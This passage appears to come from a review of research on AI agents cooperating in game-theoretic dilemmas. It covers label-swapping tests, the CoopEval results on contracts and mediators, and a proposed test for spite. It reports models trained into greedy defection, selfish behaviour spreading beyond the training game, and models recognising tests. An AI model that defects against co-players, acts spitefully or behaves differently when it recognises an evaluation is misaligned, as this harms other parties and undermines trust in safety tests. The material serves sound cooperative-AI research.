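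Other tests suggest that the small model's choices depended partly on the labels and their position. When the researchers kept the training labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral ones looked worse, because each kept choosing its usual label. The new labels didn't remove this problem completely, because the lower-numbered one still meant "cooperate" and still came first in the payoff table. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference, but reversing both made the selfish model again appear more cooperative than the moral ones.

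The models' learned behavior also carried over to prompts that mentioned no payoffs. When a prompt mentioned only a game and two numbered actions, most models chose one of the actions over 80% of the time, often in the pattern they had learned. When the dilemma was about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, their choices were closer to random and only leaned the way they had been trained. The selfish model also tended to defect against a cooperative co-player when the prompt mentioned no points, so bad behavior can spread beyond the training game as easily as good behavior.

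The training prompt is also a problem, because the model was always asked which action would give the highest score, even when the reward was moral. A model that learned to answer "action1" may have adopted a value, or may instead have learned a wrong answer to a question about points.

More varied training tasks may help. *MoralReason* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on written moral dilemmas and tested on dilemmas unlike those in training. A score for agreement with utilitarian reasoning rose from about 0.21 to 0.96, and one for deontological reasoning rose from about 0.21 to 0.66, though virtue ethics was harder to teach. The models chose between answers to a dilemma, with no co-player that could respond to their choice, so the scores are weak evidence of how they would cooperate.

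### What success in a simple game proves

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* is sceptical of experiments like these. Besides the problems of wording and of models that recognise a test, it holds that the classic games are too simple to show how agents will behave in real settings. More complicated scenarios don't easily solve this, because they make it hard to tell whether an agent cooperated or merely reasoned well.

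In Tennant's work, swapping the labels changed how moral a model appeared, even though the game stayed the same. Piche and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour could depend on the required answer format. Hiding the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma may not prevent a model from recognising it, since the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 appear in many accounts of the game.

The argument for simple games is that they make it possible to isolate causes. In Trust-and-Split, perfect cooperation scores 50 and mutual greed 27.5, so when removing one term from the update lowers the score to 29, that term's effect is fairly clear. In a real business negotiation, nobody would know the best possible result, and many other things would vary between negotiations. The Foundation partly agrees. It considers simple games easier to interpret and simulations useful for testing predictions about agents with known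 properties, but it objects to using them as the basis for judging whether an agent is safe.

By this standard, Piche's negative finding is stronger than the positive one. A few games are enough to show that ordinary training can turn a helpful model into a greedy one. They also support the Foundation's suspicion that the good behaviour of today's assistants is little evidence of how agents trained for other purposes will behave. A claim that Advantage Alignment makes agents safe to deploy would need far more evidence, from groups of more than two agents and from games the agents had not trained on.

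### How much the rules decide

An agent's behaviour in a game also depends on what the rules allow. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and the underlying dilemmas the same and changed only the rules. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points.

In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The first column of results averages over all combinations of models. The second shows the outcome after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

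| Rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single game, no added rule | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Reputation, with co-players' earlier contacts | 22.7% | not tested |
| Reputation, own record only | 32.1% | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same co-player | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Mediator | 69.5% | 100.0% |
| Contract | 80.1% | 99.9% |

Without added rules, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used written reasoning. With the same weights, the models scored 11 times higher when they could sign contracts. Calling a model cooperative or uncooperative therefore means little without stating the rules of the test.

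A contract can make cooperation the better choice for each player. In Tewolde's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must give the other 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better by one point whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating on behalf of both players if both hand over their decision, and defecting on behalf of a player who does so alone.

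The models had to write the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them, so these results partly reflect their skill at both. The contracts for the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperation the safe choice 81% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that repeated play, reputation with enough information, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the large differences between these mechanisms must come from how well the models used them. With reputation, the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no record.

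GPT-4o illustrates the Foundation's worry about accidental cooperation. Its reasoning sometimes identified one action as better in every case, but it then chose at random to remain unpredictable. It cooperated in about half of the single games, which may result as much from this confused reasoning as from an intent to cooperate.

The 99.2% figure for repeated play can be reconciled with Piche's results, in which repeated play did not stop models from becoming greedy, because the simulated selection changed only how common each model was. Several of the models already reciprocated, so they did well with one another and spread. Piche's ordinary training changed the policies themselves, and it could reduce a model's willingness to cooperate before its co-player had learned to reward cooperation. Selection can thus favour cooperation among agents that already reciprocate, even though learning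 from individual rewards can destroy that reciprocity.

### Whether training data can make spite likelier

Greedy play in these games doesn't reveal what a model has learned to want. When an agent claims all the coins with a losing hand, it gains 5 points and its co-player loses 50. Training the agent on its own score reinforces this move equally whether the agent wants to gain the 5 points or wants its co-player to lose the 50. The second motive is spite, one of several other-regarding goals (goals that depend on how others fare).

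The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded a project by Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk for 2025 to 2026. It investigates whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contain more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, two models with different earlier training data could learn the same greedy play from the same game but behave differently elsewhere. A designer would then have to choose the earlier training text as well as the games.

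Trust-and-Split could be changed to tell the two motives apart. After each round, the agent could choose to destroy some of the coins of a co-player it will not meet again, without gaining anything itself. A merely greedy agent would have no reason to do this.
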